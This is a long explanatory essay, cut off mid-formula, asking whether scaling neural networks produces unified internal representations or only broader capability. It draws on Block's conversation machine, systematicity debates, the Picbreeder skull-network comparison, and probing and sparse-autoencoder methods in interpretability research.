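# Does scaling deep learning produce structured understanding, or only capability?

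## Capability, structure, and why correct outputs cannot tell them apart

Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples instead of relying on rules written by hand. It produced the language models behind today's chatbots, and most of the systems that recognise images or predict the shapes of proteins. Much of the progress has come from making the networks bigger, and bigger networks perform better on most tasks. Researchers disagree about what happens inside them as they grow. Some think a network that performs better must also have organised its knowledge better, with each concept stored in one place and available wherever it applies. Others think a network can keep covering more cases by accumulating partial, overlapping rules, and that nobody looking only at its answers would notice.

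### Weights, activations and scale

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights stay fixed once training ends and store what the network has learned, while the activations change with each input, such as a sentence or picture, and hold information about it. A network's representation of something is the way its weights and activations encode information about that thing.

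Training sets a network's weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word or piece of a word. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is called gradient descent, and training repeats it a vast number of times. The loss depends on outputs, and although training programs often add a mild penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions, nothing in the procedure directly checks whether the network's internal structure is tidy.

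Scaling means adding parameters (the weights and constants), training data, and compute, the amount of arithmetic that training uses. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion two years later. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that PaLM did better on the standard tests of language understanding, often matching or beating people. The loss falls so regularly with size that researchers fit it with curves known as scaling laws. But the loss could fall for different reasons. More parameters give a network room for both better rules and more special cases, and more data raises coverage, the share of possible cases that the training examples contain or closely resemble.

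Superposition also matters to anyone examining a network's internals. The activations of a layer with n units are a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A common working hypothesis is that a network encodes a feature, such as "furry" or "in French", as a direction in that space. At most n directions can all be perpendicular to one another, and a language model has to represent far more features than that, so the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, at strength 1, the readings along B and C are −0.5, which a function that sets negative values to zero removes. When A and B are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. These distortions are called interference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that networks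 can tolerate interference because few features matter in any one context and because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition makes a network hard to read because each unit takes part in many features, but it does not show that the network is badly organised. A network can represent a feature only once and reuse it everywhere, even if that feature shares its units with a hundred others.

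### Two ways to add

Capability is how well a system performs on a stated range of tasks, judged only by its outputs. Structured understanding is an internal organisation that represents each regularity of a domain once, keeps it separate from unrelated ones, and reuses it wherever it applies. Neither term implies consciousness, and neither settles whether symbols mean anything to the system that handles them. John Searle raised that question in 1980 with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

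A machine that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 could look up each answer in a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 stored answers. It could instead use the rule that children learn at school, which is to add the units digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry 1 if the result is ten or more, and then add the tens digits and any carried 1. For 47 + 85, the rule gives 7 + 5 = 12, so the machine writes 2 and carries 1, then computes 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, which makes the answer 132. The table has 132 in the cell for 47 and 85. Both machines would get full marks on a test of all 10,000 sums.

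The table of two-digit sums has no entry for 247 + 385, and a table for three-digit sums would need a million entries. The rule for column addition gives 632 by adding one more column. Someone who fills in the two-digit table from examples needs all 10,000 sums, or 5,050 if they know that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Learning the rule takes the 100 sums of two single digits and the instruction about carrying. Fifty well-chosen two-digit sums contain all 100 digit pairs, but only a learner already disposed to look for that kind of rule would learn much from them.

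The two machines also produce different errors when edited, so an engineer who had never seen inside either one could tell from the pattern of errors which she had damaged. Changing one cell of the table makes one of the 10,000 answers wrong. In the other machine, changing the digit fact 7 + 5 from 12 to 13 makes 199 answers wrong: the hundred sums with 7 and 5 in the units column and the hundred with 7 and 5 in the tens column, minus the one sum that is in both groups. Deleting the carry out of the units column makes 4,500 answers wrong, each by exactly ten.

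Real networks may fall between these two extremes. A machine could have two complete column rules, one for sums about money and one for sums about distances. It would add three-digit numbers correctly, but breaking 7 + 5 in the money rule would not affect sums about distances. Success on unfamiliar sums therefore rules out the plain table, but it doesn't show whether the machine has one addition rule or several.

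### Block's machine and the phrase book

The examiner could expose the addition table by setting a longer sum. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could not be exposed this way. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. There are finitely many sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them all, keeps those that read as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, and stores them in the machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence.

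Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, and Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its answers belongs to the programmer who thought of them. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. His example separates *capability* from *process* even more sharply than the addition case does, because the machine matches an intelligent speaker on every input that could arise in the hour, including those that nobody tries.

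Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large. He calculated that if 10¹⁵ of an estimated 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences make sense, and a conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition, which was his aim. Some philosophers still reject the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its inner process.

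No trained network could store the table's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so one that converses well on topics it has never met must be compressing somehow. That rules out the complete table, but it doesn't show that the network has found the underlying rules. The network could instead resemble a smaller hybrid that Block sketched, which combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those of an early chatbot that turned the user's keywords into questions. As Block also pointed out, anyone who amends the definition to require sensible replies *without* an explosion of memory has already agreed that a system's internal workings matter.

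A second argument came from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism was the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. On the rival classical view, thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a program does. Fodor and Pylyshyn first argued that human abilities are unbounded in principle. Someone who knows how to add can do any number of sums, so people cannot be adding by "storing all the pairs that define a function". Connectionists could deny that any real ability is unbounded, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied more on a weaker premise, that the ability to understand some sentences comes together with the ability to understand certain others. They called this systematicity. For example, nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".

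They compared native speakers with someone who learns a language from an enormous phrase book. The learner can memorise any page without knowing the rest, so he might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. (They conceded that vocabulary is different, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".) They explained this by saying that the two sentences, and the two thoughts, consist of the same parts in different positions. They believed that connectionist networks lack parts of this kind, and concluded that the mind is not such a network, except perhaps as the hardware that runs a classical system.

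The connectionist reply was that networks can have parts after all. Paul Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, had shown a way to build them in 1987, and his later paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* developed it. Every position in a structure (a role) gets a vector, and so does everything that can occupy one (a filler). To put a filler f in a role r, one unit for each pair of features computes the product of a feature of f and a feature of r. The whole structure is the sum over its roles:

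S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the role "lover" is (1, 0), "loved" is (0, 1), John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1). "John loves the girl" is then a grid of four activations with John in the first column and the girl in the second, and "the girl loves John" is the same grid with the columns exchanged. Multiplying the grid by a role vector gives the vector of whoever fills that role. If neither role vector contains a zero, every activation mixes values from both people, but multiplication still recovers each person's vector exactly, provided the role vectors are perpendicular and of length one.

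This refutes the claim that networks cannot have constituents, but it gives less support to the claim that they will. Smolensky designed his vectors, and gradient descent need not arrive at anything similar. A network that can be systematic can just as well resemble the phrase book. We have to find out by experiment what training produces, and the networks needed for those experiments did not exist in 1988.

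### The debate over language models

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers were still divided on whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer's best illustration of the difficulty is an older model, Google's BERT, which came close to human scores on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gave an argument and two statements, and the task was to choose the statement consistent with the argument. A research group then noticed that words like "not" in a statement helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the items so that this cue no longer worked, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing. The group could make this check only because it had spotted the cue. Mitchell and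 Krakauer suspect that at the scale of later models, any such test may contain correlations too subtle for people to find.

They say human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as compressed models of what causes what, and they compare its growth to the progression from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. They ask whether language models form anything like this, and whether scaling gives "ever better concepts". They also allow that if a huge system of correlations did everything that human concepts do, it might deserve to count as a different mode of understanding, and "shortcut" might be the wrong word for it.

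Beckmann and Queloz think that evidence from inside the models has since made the purely statistical picture hard to sustain. They distinguish tiers of understanding:

- *Conceptual*: the model connects many appearances of one thing to a single internal feature. Their example is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When researchers forced its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
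- *State-of-the-world*: the model links features into facts, and in some cases updates them as a situation changes.
- *Principled*: the model replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them.

They are more reserved about whole models than the tiers suggest, describing a language model as a "motley mix" in which mechanisms from every tier run alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts. One piece of evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who sorted a model's components by how sharply the average loss rises when their weights change. The loss rises sharply for components that many inputs rely on, and barely changes for those that serve only a few. Removing the components that serve few inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation and the answering of factual questions from memory, but left logical reasoning largely intact. So shared mechanisms do exist,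 but they don't always determine the output. In work on syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that handles logical form correctly, along with others that respond to whether the premises sound plausible and can override it.

The tiers therefore establish less than structured understanding requires. A model can contain a principled mechanism for a task alongside five cruder ones, with no guarantee about which will determine its output on a given input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that conventional training tends to split single concepts into redundant pieces and tangle unrelated ones together. This is the opposite of what the paper calls representational optimism, the belief that good representations arise on their own as data and compute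 grow.

The two pictures make different predictions, most of them already visible in the addition machines. Where training examples are sparse, a general rule should still work and a patchwork should often fail, but this test is only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of the training data. The pictures also differ on reuse. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network that does arithmetic in one place for calculus and in another for physics, so that a better method learned for one doesn't improve the other. Such a network could still get a perfect score on a benchmark with questions from both subjects. Intervening inside the network can reveal differences that a benchmark misses. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes, in discussing this same hypothesis, that two representations can agree on all observed outputs and still respond differently to intervention. But interventions can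 also miss a mechanism's role, because a spare copy can take over and hide the damage.

| Test | Structured understanding predicts | Capability without structure predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar parts | Performance holds where the training data has no similar case | Performance drops as cases move away from the training data |
| Reuse across contexts | One mechanism serves every context that needs it | Separate mechanisms do the same job in different contexts |
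| Cost of learning something related | Few further examples, and an improvement in one context carries over to others | Many further examples, with each context needing its own |
| Effect of internal perturbation | Changing one concept alters everything that depends on it and little else | Changing one piece misses some uses of the concept and disturbs unrelated ones |

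## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

Somebody designed the addition table and the column rule to differ. To see what ordinary training produces, an experimenter would ideally compare two networks with identical outputs and fully visible inner workings. Kumar and colleagues came close with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website for breeding pictures had evolved the first network, and the researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture. They published the comparison in May 2025 and a revised version in October 2026.

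The comparison is their main evidence that conventional training, by which they mean training a fixed network towards a single target, tends to fracture and entangle concepts. To illustrate entanglement, they imagine an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the background leaves. They compare such a network to code full of copy-pasted routines. They don't claim that gradient descent must always produce this result, and they expect the same problem from other methods that aim at one fixed goal.

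### A network that turns positions into colours

Each network is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The inputs are the horizontal position x and the vertical position y, both between −1 and 1, the distance from the centre d = 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant 1. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture.

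Most networks apply the same fixed function in every unit, but in a CPPN some units apply a sine or a cosine, some an S-shaped curve, and some the bell-shaped curve 2e^(−t²) − 1, where t is the unit's total. The choice of function makes certain regularities easy to produce. A bell-shaped unit that receives only x gives 2e^(−0.25) − 1 ≈ 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later unit that gets its horizontal information only through this one will treat left and right alike, so the network can specify an eye socket once and have it appear on both sides. Similarly, a sine unit makes repeating stripes easy to produce.

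Since the inputs are positions on a square, a researcher can also draw what any single unit does by recording its activation at every pixel and colouring low values red and high values blue. The bell-shaped unit above would look like a vertical blue band that fades towards the edges. Nobody can do this for a language model, because the inputs would be all the texts a person might type, which can't be laid out in the same way.

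### How the skull evolved, and how the copy learned

The website, Picbreeder, showed a visitor fifteen pictures, each generated by a different CPPN. The visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program made the next fifteen by mutating the chosen networks, and by crossing them if there were several. Visitors could publish any picture they liked, and other visitors could continue from it.

The program used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very small networks, randomly changes their weights, and occasionally adds a unit or a connection. A unit added downstream of a symmetric one can inherit its symmetry. The program had no target. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and something like a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything resembled a skull.

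Evolution had left the network with irregular wiring, including connections that jumped over several layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave this wiring fresh random weights and trained it to draw the skull, all three attempts got stuck on poor pictures. So they rewrote the evolved network as a regular stack, in which each layer receives input only from the layer before it. A connection from layer 2 to layer 7, for example, became a chain of units that pass the number along unchanged. The rewritten network computes exactly what the original did. The rewrite also makes the comparison fairer, because it guarantees that the architecture has at least one well-organised setting of its weights for training to find.

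They then randomised the weights of the layered network and trained it to match the skull at each of the 65,536 points on a 256 × 256 grid. The loss was the average squared difference between the network's colours and the original's. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using every pixel. The finished picture looks the same as the evolved one.

### What the units and the weights show

In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the end. Different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Many units only relay a pattern from an earlier layer, and the network contains just 24 distinct patterns.

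The trained copy has far more patterns, and most of them are lopsided. Many are fine ripples that resemble no part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues could find no symmetry in the twelve layers before the output layer, where the two halves of the picture first match. The copy draws the left and right sides separately, and they match because the target image is symmetrical.

The second kind of evidence comes from weight sweeps, in which the experimenter varies one weight while holding the others fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. Sweeping one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth. Sweeping another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. Sweeping a weight in the copy smears or warps the skull, and almost always breaks the symmetry without making a recognisable change to the face.

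The same difference appeared with two more pictures from the site, a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple only swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple, sweeps that change the fruit's size also change its stem, and the stem's colour shifts with the background's. The disorder persisted when the researchers trained ordinary networks whose units all turn negative totals into zero, so the mixture of unit functions does not explain it. Those networks contain recognisable skulls overlaid with ripples that cancel out at the end. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly comparison in *Are UFOs Real?* and found the same contrast, though two of them had also worked on the original paper.

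These observations directly concern two of the differences between structured understanding and a patchwork. The evolved network reuses one description for both sides of the skull, and changing one of its weights has a coherent effect. The sweeps provide less evidence about how easily each network would learn something new. Kumar and colleagues expect the evolved network to adapt more easily to a different skull or a face, because small steps in its weights lead to other plausible skulls, but in their experiment they did not train both networks on a new picture and compare the number of steps.

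### How far one picture can stand for a language model

The skull picture is a complete record of what a CPPN does, with one input and one output at each pixel, unlike a single picture from an image generator, which is only one output. An examiner who tried every pixel would find no difference between the original and the copy, just as an hour's conversation could not expose Block's machine. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" for this reason, and they use the picture to represent everything a language model might answer to every possible prompt.

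The skull result shows that gradient descent can produce a network that performs almost perfectly over its whole domain but has no single representation of the domain's most obvious regularity. We therefore can't infer from a low loss alone that a network is well organised.

The analogy is a weaker guide to what language models are like. The copy was trained on every case on which anyone would judge it, so having two separate halves did not hurt its performance. A language model is trained on a tiny share of possible texts and has to do well on the rest. It also has limited room for an enormous amount of material, which creates some pressure to share a mechanism wherever sharing lowers the loss. A comparable test for the skull networks would be to compute their colours outside the frame. At x = 2 and x = −2, a network that gets its symmetry from bell-shaped units should still give roughly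 matching colours, while there is no reason to expect this of the copy.

Kumar and colleagues give an argument for the opposite view. A language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Predicting the calculus texts requires some arithmetic before the model has a good general method for it, so the quickest way to lower the loss may be to develop a separate, local method for calculus. A child who is still learning to count ignores calculus. They suggest that people also reorganise what they know later, as when someone realises that two overlapping maps show the same place. The argument is plausible, but the skull experiment doesn't test it, because a single picture has no earlier and later subjects to learn.

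Architecture complicates matters further. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text, so some reuse is built in. Many large models also send different inputs to different sub-networks, known as experts. This might keep unrelated skills apart, or force several experts to learn the same principle separately. Kumar and colleagues raise both possibilities and leave the question open.

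### Pencils, chickens and an extra thumb

To connect the skull with real systems, Kumar and colleagues collected examples of models that apply an idea in one context but not in another. In the oldest example, GPT-3 counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in each of three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in each of three trials. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for the two kinds of object.

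The evidence is weaker than that, because asking one question three times amounts to little more than one test item, and nobody checked which units inside the model did the adding. A single addition mechanism would also produce 10 if the model passed it the wrong number of geese.

GPT-4 answered the chicken question correctly for every kind of object tested. The paper offers two explanations, both consistent with these correct answers. Perhaps the separate methods for adding had merged into one, or perhaps GPT-4 had seen enough examples to cover both cases with separate methods, as the trained network does for the two sides of the skull.

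Two later examples come from GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, and the October 2026 revision still relies on them, although that model is now several generations old. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers, but failed in all three attempts with the list of words "I am coming for tomorrow that way". Each time it replaced "I", it also changed "am" to "are" or "were". Kumar and colleagues read this as grammar interfering with an instruction that has nothing to do with grammar. The model could equally have one general procedure for replacing items, which works until a strong habit of writing grammatical English overrides it.

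In the best-designed example, the image generator in ChatGPT was asked for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it failed in a different way each time. One ape had three fingers and two extra thumbs, while another held up two hands, each missing a finger. When the request said "man" instead of "ape", the generator succeeded every time. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model hasn't learned what an extra thumb is. Structured understanding would carry over from the man to the ape, so the failure is evidence that the model lacks it, but it doesn't show why the model failed. The model might have two separate procedures for adding a thumb, as Kumar and colleagues suppose, or one procedure that works on a good representation of human hands and a poor representation of ape hands.

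In such cases, they take a model's failure as a sign of fracture, but when a newer model succeeds, they point out, correctly, that better coverage may be hiding the fracture. Correct answers therefore can't count against the hypothesis, so the decisive evidence has to come from inside the models. They do cite studies in which researchers found collections of narrow rules inside a network that plays Othello and inside language models that do arithmetic. They add that superposition may itself be a consequence of fracture and entanglement. That is harder to accept, because a shortage of units is enough to produce superposition.

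### Objections to the skull

**The wrong axes.** Call a layer's activations h and the next layer's matrix of weights W. For any rotation Q of the layer's space,

W h = (W Qᵀ)(Q h)

so the rotated numbers Q h carry the same information, and the next layer could use them equally well. Perhaps the copy has neat features that lie along directions other than its individual units, and the unit pictures merely show them from a bad angle.

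As a check, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and found the copy only slightly better organised. They also swept weights along random directions, which amounts to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful, symmetric ways, while the copy's image still lost its structure.

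A little algebra supports them. Every unit's pattern is a weighted sum of the rotated features, and a sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric. If some rotation made all the features in a layer symmetric, all of its units would be symmetric too, and in the copy they plainly aren't. A rotation could still collect the symmetric content into a few directions and leave the asymmetric content in the others. Random sweeps can't rule this out, because a random direction would usually mix the two. So the objection doesn't refute the claim that the copy is disorderly overall, but part of the copy could still be orderly.

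Kumar and colleagues say they chose sweeps for the published figures that show each network in its best light but are still typical of most of its weights. They released the complete set for all three pictures, so readers can check the selection. However, the paper doesn't count the meaningful sweeps by a stated rule, so the comparison depends on the viewer's judgment.

A deeper difficulty is that sweeps favour the evolved network. Picbreeder's program made offspring largely by changing weights, and visitors chose among the results. A network whose picture fell apart after a slight change would have produced few offspring that anyone wanted. Over generations, these choices favoured networks that respond well to the kind of change a sweep makes, while nothing in the copy's training rewarded this. Kumar and colleagues regard such adaptability as a merit of open-ended search, which collects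 interesting results without a fixed goal. It may well be one, but it gives the evolved network an advantage when sweeps are used to compare the two.

The people choosing the images may have favoured symmetry, since people generally like it. Kumar and colleagues agree that this probably helped, as did starting with small networks, which is how NEAT works. They doubt that NEAT alone explains the result, citing a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without people choosing. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Even so, the skull comparison changes the search method, the absence of a target, the growth of the network and the human selectors all at once, so it shows that a better-organised network exists but not which of these differences produced it.

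The human choices also gave the evolved network information that the copy never received. People who know what faces look like had picked out the long line of different pictures that led to it. The copy can fairly be criticized for lacking a single representation of symmetry, since the symmetry is visible in one skull. But it could not have learned from one still picture that a jaw can open while the eyes stay put. Kumar and colleagues draw the more hopeful lesson that a network can acquire separate controls for jaw and eyes without a large collection of skulls with open and closed mouths.

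Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in place of its human visitors. Ten of these agents worked in parallel on a shared archive. Each chose among fifteen pictures for twenty generations, then published one. The researchers compared the results with 9,758 pictures people published between 2008 and about 2016, and found the human archive more evocative and more diverse. People also made bolder jumps between subjects. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a line bred by the agents reached a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. On one measure of visual variety, agents following their own preferences scored 0.614 and agents choosing entirely at random scored 0.610.

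Who chooses the pictures evidently affects how they look. That doesn't show whether it also affects the networks' internal organisation, and Earle and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce the quality of Picbreeder's representations. If someone drew the units of the agent-bred networks and found early symmetry there too, human taste would become a much less likely explanation for the symmetry in the skull network.

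A network trained to draw a single skull gains nothing from knowing that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues raise this point and ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions. At some point it might become easier to learn the symmetry once, and the network might reorganise itself. They leave the experiment to others, but argue that the frontiers of knowledge will always have little data, so fracture would persist there even if it disappeared elsewhere. This claim is more modest than their original one, because it allows that scale can organise a network's knowledge of well-covered subjects and denies only that it does the same for subjects with little data.

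Depth and wiring matter as well as data. When experimenters remove largely duplicate connections from a twelve-layer copy of the skull network and retrain the rest, ordinary gradient descent can produce symmetric and separable features. The effect disappears with eleven or thirteen layers. It also disappeared when a single network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, although training on three unrelated objects is a poor substitute for training on many skulls. Those experiments use a vision-language model instead of people to score whether a perturbed picture shows a meaningful change, so the results depend on what that model classifies as meaningful. Sheppard and colleagues produced more regular patterns by training a second network to promote them. Fracture therefore looks like a common but avoidable outcome of gradient descent in these small networks.

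Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, have had growing success, and Nick Cammarata suggested in 2026 that neural representations are easier to understand than first thought. Sheppard and colleagues answer that this research mostly describes representations and seldom evaluates them. The distinction is sound, because an engineer could understand every step of the machine with separate addition rules for money and distances, and the machine would still have one rule too many. But evaluation needs a standard, and for the skull that standard was an evolved network with the same output. No language model has a counterpart of that kind, so researchers need another way to tell whether its concepts are unified.

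## What a probe can show about a network's representations

Researchers usually look for a concept inside a language model by training a much smaller model, called a probe. The probe takes the language model's activations as input and predicts some fact about the text, such as whether a word is a noun or where a city is.

### How to fit a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model of the time that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations. They ran 39,832 sentences through it and saved the list h for every word. Linguists had already labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. ELMo's own weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the probe, which consists of a matrix W and a list of constants b:

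probabilities of the 45 labels = softmax(Wh + b)

Wh + b is a list of 45 scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probe chose the right label for 97.2% of words in sentences held back from its training.

This probe is linear, because each score is a weighted sum of the activations. Each row of W is a direction, and the score measures how far h points along it. So a linear probe works well when the network encodes a property as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks generally do this. A more powerful probe has one or two layers of its own between the activations and the scores.

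A score like 97.2% does not show that the network uses parts of speech, though people who see it tend to conclude that the network represents them, and often that it uses them too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true statements from lies with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, and infers that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. The score shows that truths and lies produce different activations in that layer, but those differences may have no effect on anything the model does afterwards.

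The probe may also be computing the answer itself. If a layer held only the digits of 47 and 85, and not their sum, a probe large enough to learn addition could still predict 132 from it.

### Random labels

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 labels at random, and gave the word that label wherever it appeared. "Love" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

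selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a small probe gets 950 of 1,000 real labels right and 600 of 1,000 random ones. Its selectivity is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points. A larger probe gets 960 and 920 right, so its selectivity is 4 points. The larger probe is more accurate on the real labels, but it does nearly as well on the random ones.

The actual results were similar. The linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and a probe with one hidden layer had 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that the probe there was partly guessing the label from the word.

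*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't behave like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the best way to solve a control task is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) fairly questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels, because activations that identify a word also determine the label assigned to it.

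Later researchers have adapted the control to test for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when an experimenter copies them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than their counterparts with shuffled labels.

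Testing a probe on random labels shows whether it memorises, but not whether it detects some other property correlated with the label. A probe for proper nouns that detected only capital letters would still have high selectivity.

### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a count of bits. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send him the labels. With 45 possible labels, each one takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits to send. If they share a probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for p = 0.99. But Bob starts without a probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get one to him.

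In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels at full price. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With K possible labels, and pᵢ for the probe after i blocks, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples gives a short code. The alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

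L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)]

Here α is the range of weights that Alice and Bob expected before training, β is the range after training, and KL measures how far β departs from α. A probe that depends on many precise weights takes many bits to transmit.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which gives a word the same activations in every sentence, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real grammatical labels and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the layer represents random labels better than grammar. The online code gave the more sensible order, since it was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was misleading about this layer in eight cases and code length in none.

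Code length is more relevant than accuracy to whether a network has structured understanding, because such understanding should let the network learn something related from few examples. But code length still measures how easily a probe, rather than the network itself, can learn from the activations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that the amount of information in a representation is different from how easily it can be extracted, and that a restricted probe may miss information that is present.

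### Networks that have learned nothing

A different control keeps the labels and replaces the network with an untrained one of the same design. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the linear probe still labelled 96.3% of words correctly. The random weights mix information from neighbouring words, and the probe can learn to use it.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a wider gap for a model whose activations encode street intersections in Manhattan. A linear probe predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988. R² is the fraction by which the probe reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The same probe reached 0.534 and 0.474 on a randomly initialised model. Training clearly added a great deal, but less than it would have if the random model had scored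 0.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict human emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The paper argues that interpretability research has similar problems and recommends routinely comparing results with those from random networks. It also identifies an error that such comparisons do not fully remove, which is to treat a probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

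### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations x from a short list of ingredients:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x, often 16 to 64 times as long, and f typically sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises

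‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

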